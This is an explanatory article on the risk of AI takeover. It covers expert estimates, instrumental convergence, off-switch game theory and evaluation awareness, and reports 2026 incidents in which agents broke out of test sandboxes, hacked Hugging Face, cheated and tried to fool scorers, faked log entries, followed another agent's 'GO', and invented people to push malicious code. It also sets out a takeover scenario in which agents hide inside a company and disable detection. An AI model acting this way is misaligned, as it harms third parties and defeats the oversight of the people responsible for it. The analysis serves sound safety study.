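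Those 18 risks overlap heavily. A single cyberattack could count as a dangerous capability, a weapon and a result of competition between companies. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%, but with the overlap, the panel's real estimate of the combined risk could be far lower. "Catastrophe" also covered any event that caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and IDM adds that severe damage to democracy or privacy would count too. The results are therefore of little use for judging the risk of a takeover. When panel members named their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%.

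### From near zero to near certainty

Famous AI researchers disagree far more than the survey medians suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. A *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr calls this the most extreme form of the warning. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, according to Field.

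Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives a much lower figure. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans at 10%, potentially within a decade. He told the BBC, "It doesn't seem unreasonable to me." Yoshua Bengio, who like Hinton signed the 2023 statement on extinction, also considers AI a possible danger to civilisation.

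Yann LeCun put the probability below 1% in 2023. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio for the same line of research, so a lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain his doubts.

Other sceptics gave Field different reasons. One expert argued that neural networks could never produce AGI, and another that current language models have no motives of their own. A third thought the more pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

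### Did the summer of 2026 change experts' minds?

In September 2026, several people from the leading AI companies publicly warned of extinction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

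The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. He said he stayed because he believed his work reduced the danger.

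These statements are good evidence that some people inside the companies are seriously worried, but weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think. SMARTmania notes that Palisade found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. Employees who think the danger is small also have less reason to speak publicly about it.

Interviews suggest that company researchers expect more dramatic change than academics do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves.

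The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% of this small sample thought the main danger of the next ten years was malicious use by people, and 28.2% chose economic and political effects. Fewer still chose AI systems with the wrong goals. Most Americans in Quinnipiac University's September poll likewise worried more about people using AI for harm than about AI acting alone.

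Nearly 40% of the researchers wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. Together they make up about 55%, compared with the 34% who favoured a slower pace in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. The difference is too large to be due to chance alone, but the two surveys recruited different people and asked different questions.

Their estimates of the danger show no similar rise. Just over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century, while 51% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 gave at least that chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that 48.5% of the Cybernews respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29.1% expected it to be bad.

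## What does the popular picture of a takeover get right and wrong?

The popular picture is right in its central worry that AI systems can do things their makers never wanted and that people can be slow to notice. It is wrong about the motive for a takeover and most of the mechanics. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were trying to beat a test, and nothing suggests they were trying to rule anyone.

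### Films and headlines

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, researchers at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works about AI and published the results in 2019. They sorted the material into four hopes, each with a matching fear. They paired the fear of an uprising with the hope of dominance, the wish to use AI for power over others. The fear is that an AI strong enough to defeat people's enemies could also defeat the people who built it.

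Britain's Royal Society observed in 2018 that popular stories tend to give AI a humanlike body and to show either utopia or disaster. Nick Bostrom blames a "good story bias", since a film needs a villain and heroes with some chance of winning.

News reports in 2026 drew on the same films. The computer scientist Cal Newport collected early coverage of the July break-in, including an Associated Press remark that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, "did warn us". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described three successive "AI civilisations", a framing that a professor at the Brussels university VUB criticised as anthropomorphic. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* complained of "hundreds of breathless headlines". The critics have a point about the tone, but an event can be serious even if journalists describe it badly.

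### Does the machine have to turn evil?

In films, the machine usually comes to hate or fear people. Researchers worry more about a capable system with a slightly wrong goal. The physicist Stephen Hawking said the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He compared people to ants, and AI to an engineer who has nothing against ants but wants to flood their land for a hydroelectric dam.

Suppose a restaurant owner tells an AI assistant to raise her average online rating, which is 4.2 stars from 100 reviews. She wants happier guests, but the rating is easier to measure. A month of better service might raise it to 4.3, while fifty fake five-star reviews would raise it to about 4.5 overnight. An assistant that compares plans only by the rating they produce will choose the fake reviews.

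Now suppose the owner is about to find out. If she switches the assistant off and deletes the fakes, the rating falls back to 4.2. A plan that keeps her from finding out, or locks her out of the settings, scores higher. The assistant has no grudge against her, but she could now prevent a 4.5-star rating.

Researchers have often seen the first half of this story, in which a system scores well on a task in a way nobody intended. They call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie that grants wishes too literally. The second half, in which the system protects itself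 from correction, rests more on theory.

### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

According to the theory of instrumental convergence, different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described these intermediate goals as "drives" in 2008, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess both do better with more computing power, and neither can finish if somebody switches it off.

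A small calculation shows why the final goal might matter so little. Suppose an agent can bring about any of nine outcomes while it runs, but only one, its own shutdown, if it stops. If its favourite of the ten is chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that it has to keep running to get it. With 99 outcomes available while running, the chance rises to 99%. In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues proved more generally that in many simplified environments, most possible goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open.

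The proof's weak point is that it assumes goals are chosen at random, whereas developers train models to follow instructions and accept correction. The proof also concerns ideal agents that always find the best plan, which no existing model does. It doesn't show how hard an agent would fight, and an assistant booking one restaurant table, for example, would gain almost nothing from a second data centre.

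The full argument for a takeover needs several more steps:

1. People build AI agents that can plan over long periods and act in the world.
2. At least one agent has a goal that differs from what its makers intended.
3. The agent gathers access and resources because they serve that goal.
4. It evades or resists people's attempts to correct it.
5. It wins against everyone who tries to stop it.

The argument doesn't depend on an AI hating people, but it does depend on every step happening. If someone gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of a takeover is 59%. At 60% per step it is 8%, and at 30% it is about one in 400. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce the huge disagreements among experts about the chance of a takeover. Treating a takeover as either science fiction or a certainty is a mistake, because most combinations of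 reasonable answers give a probability somewhere in between.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July break-in is relevant to the middle steps. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software, with weaker safeguards than its customers get. It meant the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. They got around both restrictions, then entered parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this.

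OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

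The investigators could follow the agents' motives because these models write out their reasoning as they work. Here, "believed" is shorthand for what an agent wrote in that reasoning and what it did next.

The trouble began with tasks that looked impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents soon got the right answers by cheating. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check their methods, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check methods, so the agents gained no points from the attack.

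Pueyo guessed in an early commentary, *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, that "the malicious AI won". Later reports do not support either claim, that the AI was malicious or that it won. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Some of the behaviour does match the theory. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained a faked entry, though these were all small tests. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans"; they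 were trying to deceive the scorer instead.

Other agents refused to take part. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent hesitated because nobody had authorised an attack on real systems, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

### Anthropic's review and the British tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which ended with a Claude model inside the real systems of three organisations. The instructions described everything as a simulation with no internet access, but there was access because of a misunderstanding with a contractor.

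The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised this in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all and released a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic says that newer models may respond better, but that three isolated cases can't establish this.

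The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in late July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval, but the project's human maintainer refused.

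| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Internet access | Agents broke through the restrictions | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Known effect outside the test | Agents took limited private data from Hugging Face | Models entered the systems of three organisations | AISI found no real-world harm |
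| How it came to light | Hugging Face reported an intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its agents | Anthropic reviewed old records | AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic |

These figures don't show how often AI agents misbehave. Nine of AISI's ten runs involved Mythos 5. AISI used it in 43 runs, so it went out of bounds in about one in five. Anthropic's review found such behaviour in about one run in 23,500. AISI had left the internet open, switched off the filters against misuse, and in some runs mistakenly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In other runs, though, an agent went out of bounds even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

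*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a worrying convergence across the three incidents, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. But all three took place during hacking tests, with some safeguards turned off. Agents assigned to break into computers will look for access to computers. The same behaviour from an agent booking restaurant tables or doing accounts would be stronger evidence for instrumental convergence.

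### Did the agents go rogue?

Experts disagree more about the word "rogue" than about the facts. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, says that the agent had not gone rogue because it did what OpenAI asked, though it cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts "rogue" if it means far outside what the developer intended, without any malicious goal. Hobbhahn's definition is more useful here because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the test, and several agents wrote that it wasn't before they did it.

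Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, calls the rogue AI story a distraction from OpenAI's neglect of basic engineering. She says the story also benefits the company by deflecting blame and making its product look powerful. OpenAI's findings partly support her. The instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Before July, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its late-August monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, though by late August it knew what to look for. Poor engineering explains how the agents got out but not why they kept trying, so OpenAI also had an alignment problem.

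Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, draws a far more alarming conclusion. *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) quotes her as saying that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She has in mind a takeover through the AI company itself. On one reading of her argument, agents would set up a hidden operation inside the company and disable the systems that could detect it. Unsuspecting staff would keep supplying computers and handing over more of the work.

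The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out how far the July agents were from a takeover. The models never left OpenAI's hardware, and somebody could have unplugged the machines if all else had failed. This is a good reply to the fear that the agents had escaped for good, but a weaker one to Cotra's scenario, in which nobody would think of unplugging the system because it would seem to be doing its job. However, her percentage reflects a feeling about severity, and nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. The July agents did not set out to control OpenAI or a country.

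The investigation was limited because the three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the material. According to Platformer, they warn that they can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them in its analysis. That model had also carried out roughly 5% of the activity in the attack.

### Does a takeover need a mind or a body?

In *The Terminator*, the trouble starts when Skynet becomes self-aware. The researchers' argument depends on whether an agent can plan, not on whether it feels anything. Investigators explained the July attack in detail without settling whether the agents were conscious.

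A narrower kind of awareness does matter: a model's ability to recognise its own situation. In Anthropic's incidents, the difference between an exercise and a crime depended largely on whether the model understood that its target was real. Better awareness could make models safer, as with the model that stopped, but it could also help a badly aligned model behave well whenever it recognises a test.

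Most of what researchers fear doesn't require robot bodies. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that the most harmful people in history were not the physically strongest, and that they gained power by persuading others. An AI system with internet access could likewise obtain money and helpers. AISI's agent tried something similar with its invented people and failed. Everyday obstacles also hindered Mythos 5. It needed an email address, but signing up required a phone number, and getting a number required money, which it failed to obtain. It eventually found an email provider that had fewer requirements.

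The films are right that the physical world matters eventually. Power stations and chip factories depend on human workers, so an AI system that killed everyone without robots to replace them would soon stop running. An AI system that took over but left people alive and working could do without robots for much longer.

### Would it happen in one sudden revolt?

The July incident developed slowly at first, then quickly. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May. An OpenAI team saw signs of the problem in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise what the messages meant. Once agents had set up the main board on 8 July, they found a way of cheating that worked for every task in only about four hours, according to Greenblatt. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days, and OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July.

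People had their best chance to intervene in the weeks before the 11 July attack, when the signs looked like ordinary technical faults. A film would probably begin with the attack. Stories also tend to show a long war that people can win, whereas some scholars expect a real attempt to succeed or fail quickly, because a capable system would have little reason to act before it was likely to win. The July agents did not wait, which made them easier to catch.

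### What do sceptics say?

One technical objection is that current AI systems lack stable goals. Yann LeCun sees no reason to build machines with a drive for self-preservation. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people's desire to dominate came from evolution and that an AI system need not share it. In Field's survey, 37% of experts agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own. Anthropic found no sign of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". OpenAI's agents interfered with each other and set aside their ethical concerns when another agent told them to.

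The usual reply is that a system without lasting goals of its own can still do damage while pursuing a goal someone gave it. The July agents had no ambition beyond the test and still attacked a company for it. This reply works well for accidents but less well for a takeover, which would presumably require many agents to keep to one plan for months while people tried to stop them. The objection that systems lack lasting goals may also weaken with time, since companies want agents that can stick to long tasks, and the model behind most of the July activity was unusually persistent.

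Another objection is that intelligence doesn't bring power by itself. Clever people rarely run countries, and power depends on money, legal authority, armies and other people's trust. The incidents offer some support, because one careful volunteer was enough to defeat AISI's agent. But an AI, unlike a clever person, could run as a thousand copies that work day and night and share what they learn. AISI also warns that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

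This objection would not apply to a slow handover of decisions to AI, because people would be giving it the power. If businesses give AI access faster than they learn to check on it, an intelligent AI will need less help to gain power.

Sceptics also expect institutions to adapt. Pinker trusts the safety culture of engineers, who learned to build reliable bridges and aircraft. One forum writer, in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, had long thought extinction unlikely because politicians and the public would crush the companies once the danger became real. The writer still believes this, but is now much more worried because society is "mostly not waking up".

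In response, OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its monitoring, Anthropic went back through its records, and AISI changed how it runs tests. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations that Claude entered, and neither had noticed anything.

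The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident. Aviation became safe partly by investigating accidents, and the same approach should work for AI failures that people notice and survive. It can't work for a successful takeover, and it works poorly if agents learn to falsify the records investigators need. Cotra told Patel in *Ajeya Cotra* that July "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

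*'Warning shots' for AI*, published by 80,000 Hours, which has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, says the incidents show that once theoretical arguments are coming true. That is fair for the claim that capable agents will exceed their permissions in pursuit of a goal. The incidents provide much less support for the claims that such agents will resist correction over long periods and win.

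### Is misuse the bigger danger?

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of Americans said misuse of AI by people concerned them more, while 33% said autonomous AI agents did. So far, misuse has done more harm. Fraudsters already use AI to take people's money, while the incidents of 2026 did limited damage. Misuse also requires fewer assumptions, because the bad intention comes from a person, and many people already have bad intentions.

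People who give more weight to the worst outcome rank a takeover higher among the risks. Most criminals want to spend the money they make, so they need other people to stay alive, and police can arrest them. An AI system with the wrong goal might not need people, and police might not be able to stop it.

However, the two dangers share many causes and remedies. The skill that let agents break into Hugging Face would be just as useful to a criminal, and OpenAI expects other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach a similar level soon. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models, which it built largely to prevent misuse, would also have blocked what its models did in the tests. Someone who removes such safeguards to commit fraud therefore also removes a protection against harm the model might cause on its own.

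The agent that obeyed the word "GO" shows another way misuse and loss of control can be connected. It took the order from a stranger on a message board. The stranger was another agent, but a human criminal could have posted the same word. A harmful act might then begin with a person's order and continue in ways that person never intended, which would make it both misuse and loss of control.

The victim may not be able to tell the difference either. When Hugging Face first found the intrusion, it reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it.

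## Can a law make AI friendly?

A law can require companies to build friendly AI, but no company could be sure of complying, because nobody knows a method that guarantees the result. Seat belts were easier to mandate because a working design already existed. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968.

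A legal duty to make AI friendly would come before a method for doing so. Its drafters would have to state what the AI should aim for and give inspectors a way to check that it does. They would also want an off switch in case the AI turned out unfriendly. Researchers have worked on all three problems for years and have only partial answers.

### Writing down the goal

The restaurant owner whose AI program cut waste by ordering too little fish could add rules about running out, freshness and price, and the program might still find a case she hadn't thought of. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares this to what economists call incomplete contracts. No employer can write a contract that covers every situation, so employees fill the gaps with common sense and courts settle the rest. An AI system could act on a badly worded goal thousands of times before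 a court heard the first case.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that, rather than being given a written goal, a friendly AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction without giving him what he wants.

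The AI would act only where people's improved wishes agreed. Yudkowsky didn't mean a majority vote, since a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where people's wishes were too scattered to predict, a young friendly AI would ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

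This idea is attractive because it wouldn't fix one generation's opinions forever, but it is useless as a legal standard because no inspector can observe what humanity would want after thinking for longer. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: the program would be extremely hard to build, and human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reserves the idea for people who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with complicated goals, and nobody can claim that confidence today.

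Yudkowsky thought that choosing a goal for an AI was less difficult than getting it to pursue any goal as intended. For instance, an AI that learned to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He called arguing about the content of friendliness "easy, fun, and distracting". A parliament could spend years agreeing on the perfect wording of a goal and then find that engineers had no way to put it into the machine.

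### Whose values?

Companies already write rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Both companies have tried asking the public what the rules should be.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The study, *Collective Constitutional AI*, was a project of Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and other unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements.

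The participants fell into two groups based on how they voted, with nearly two-thirds in the larger one. To stop that group from deciding everything, the researchers scored each rule by multiplying together the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A rule that 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group agreed with would have the support of about three-quarters of all participants, but it would score only 0.38, and the cut-off was about 0.72. A rule with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other would score 0.77 and be included.

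The researchers then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question in a positive way, where a model might otherwise refuse to answer. Ordinary people can therefore influence a model without making it less capable. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely either model followed its rules, and they left out people who had never heard of generative AI.

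*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares reduces this problem, but it protects only a minority large and united enough to form its own group. A religious community that made up 2% of the participants and was spread across both groups could lose every vote.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several delicate questions. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed some of the Spec's rules as a result, deferred other changes, and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility.

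The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of answers, random guessing would score 50%. The ranking model had also learned from data on human preferences, so it may have matched the participants' views better than the written rules do. OpenAI did not show participants the final changes, and it made the final decisions throughout.

People agree most on the most general principles. *Apertus* (2025), which presents a Swiss language model, reports a survey of 163 Swiss residents on 11 principles for AI, in which only 0.3% of the answers expressed strong disagreement. One of the principles was to support fair and constructive group decisions, which few people would probably oppose. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls the agreement behind a single aligned model an "illusion of consensus". Everybody seems to want a truthful AI, but people differ on what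 makes something true. They disagree openly about guardrails and about how human an AI should seem.

Differences between countries make this harder. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from three leading models with each country's answers to the World Values Survey. The models' advice was more individualist than local opinion in Nigeria (by 1.85 points), India (0.82) and Germany (0.68), and less individualist in Japan (0.43). The paper concludes that models err more the further a society is from Western individualism. Nigeria fits that well, but Germany's gap is almost as large as India's, so distance from Western individualism cannot be the only cause.

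The training itself may be part of the cause. Human raters choose between answers a model has produced, and if those answers all express similar values, the raters can't show that they would have preferred something different. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that existing methods cannot learn some preferences at all. A 2026 review, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describes that paper's study as covering 15,000 people in five countries. It also cites an earlier finding that models' default answers are closest to public opinion in the United States and parts of Europe and South America.

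A legislature can settle disagreements about values for its own country by voting, as it does with taxes. But people in Lagos also use models built in California, and they didn't elect the lawmakers there. Lawmakers would probably have more success with a short list of things an AI must never do, because people who disagree about the good life can still agree that an AI shouldn't help spread a plague.

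### What a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose a law's only rule is that an AI system must never disable the software that monitors it. A system that passes all 1,000 of an inspector's independent tests might still break the rule fairly often.

If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of passing any one test would be 0.997, and the chance of passing 1,000 in a row would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. By the usual convention, the inspector can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.3%, but can't rule out any lower rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after *n* tests without a failure the upper limit is about 3 divided by *n*.

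| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate the tests leave open | Failures in ten million uses, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The real number could be zero, but nobody could tell from the tests. Rare failures are especially easy to miss. In Anthropic's review of its hacking tests, a model entered a real organisation's systems in about one run in 23,500. A model with that failure rate would pass all of 1,000 tests about 96% of the time.

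A limit like this is good enough for most products. A seat belt that jams once in a thousand crashes still saves many people, and each failure harms only those in one car. But even one failure in ten million could be too many if the failure is an AI takeover. Engineers can also calculate from a seat belt's material and stitching how much force it will bear, so a crash test confirms what they already have good reason to believe. They have no comparable theory of why a neural network behaves as it does, so they must rely almost entirely on tests.

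The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand versions of the same question provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions.

### When a model recognises the test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model might learn to recognise tests and behave better during them without anybody intending it.

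Research shows that many models can tell tests from ordinary use at least some of the time. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models may recognise many of the prompts in existing tests for deception. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a simple statistical detector to examine the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the detector picked out the test more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

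This proves only that the model contains the information. The model may not use it, and may recognise a test without behaving better because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, argues that "evaluation awareness" covers several things, and that safety claims based on standard tests can mislead unless researchers specify which one they measured.

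If a model does behave better when it recognises a test, the rule of three sets the upper limit on its failure rate too low. Suppose the model passes all 1,000 of the inspector's tests but recognises 900 of them. Only the other 100 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit rises from 0.3% to 3%, or 300,000 failures in ten million uses. If it recognises every test, the 1,000 passes set no limit, and the inspector could not tell from the results which case applied.

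Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust from cars on the road. Inspectors could likewise check how AI systems behave in real use, though this would mean reading some of what people tell their chatbots. Inspectors would also discover a dangerous failure only after it had happened.

### Would an AI let people switch it off?

If nobody can guarantee that AI will be friendly, an off switch seems the obvious safeguard. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 86% of American voters wanted one, but the institute didn't specify how it would work. Its report distinguishes control over the special chips that AI needs, control over access to a running model, and control over a data centre's power, network and building. A law can require much of this, and an inspector can check whether a circuit breaker works, but it is harder to ensure that a capable AI system won't interfere with the switch.

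Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this as a game between a person and a machine. The machine is considering an action with value *U* to the person, and only the person knows *U*. The machine can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person allows the action when *U* is above zero and otherwise switches the machine off.

Suppose the restaurant owner's AI assistant is deciding whether to change her fish supplier. It calculates a 60% chance that the change is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −20.

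| The assistant's choice | If *U* = +10 | If *U* = −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the owner | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Acting yields E[*U*], the average value of *U*, while waiting yields E[max(*U*, 0)], the average after replacing every negative value with zero. The average from waiting is never lower than E[*U*] or zero. An assistant whose only goal is the owner's good therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, because she will press it only when the action would harm her.

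An assistant that is certain of *U* gains nothing by asking its owner. If it is sure that *U* is +10, it gets 10 whether it acts or waits for her answer. If she makes a mistake one time in ten, waiting yields only 9 on average, so the assistant does better by acting without asking.

An uncertain assistant still does better by waiting, even if its owner makes the same mistakes. With the original odds and an owner who is wrong one time in ten, waiting yields 4.6, compared with −2 or 0. But once the assistant is more than about 95% sure that the change is good, it does better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that ignoring a person can sometimes be right, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

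A machine that knows nothing about its user's wishes is safe to switch off but not much use, so more uncertainty isn't always better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which recasts the game more formally, describes Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result as a fine balance, because a machine that was too uncertain would wait for permission so often that it became inefficient. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon had a machine learn a person's taste from her choices, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. They too found that the machine must be uncertain about her preferences if it is to leave the switch alone.

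### What if the machine's doubts are wrong?

The game assumes that the machine is unsure about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine with a one-in-ten chance of a programming error, a plus sign where there should be a minus. In the worst case, an action has a value of −50 for people, but the machine calculates a value of 54. It goes ahead despite an order to shut down, because it would get the wrong answer even if it knew exactly what people want. This happens 5% of the time, so the average loss is 2.5, which is more than people's maximum gain of 2.

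Carey found that a simple switch that overrides the machine's calculations did better, turning the expected loss into a gain of 0.9. But if the machine could avoid the situation in which the switch worked, the loss returned. Rewarding the machine for shutting down didn't help either, because it then shut down when nothing was wrong. Carey concluded that the earlier proofs are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", which people need most when the designers have made a mistake.

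A machine can also have a reason to bypass people even when it has made no mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that deletes files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one its code works on.

| User's system | Old code | New code |
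|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

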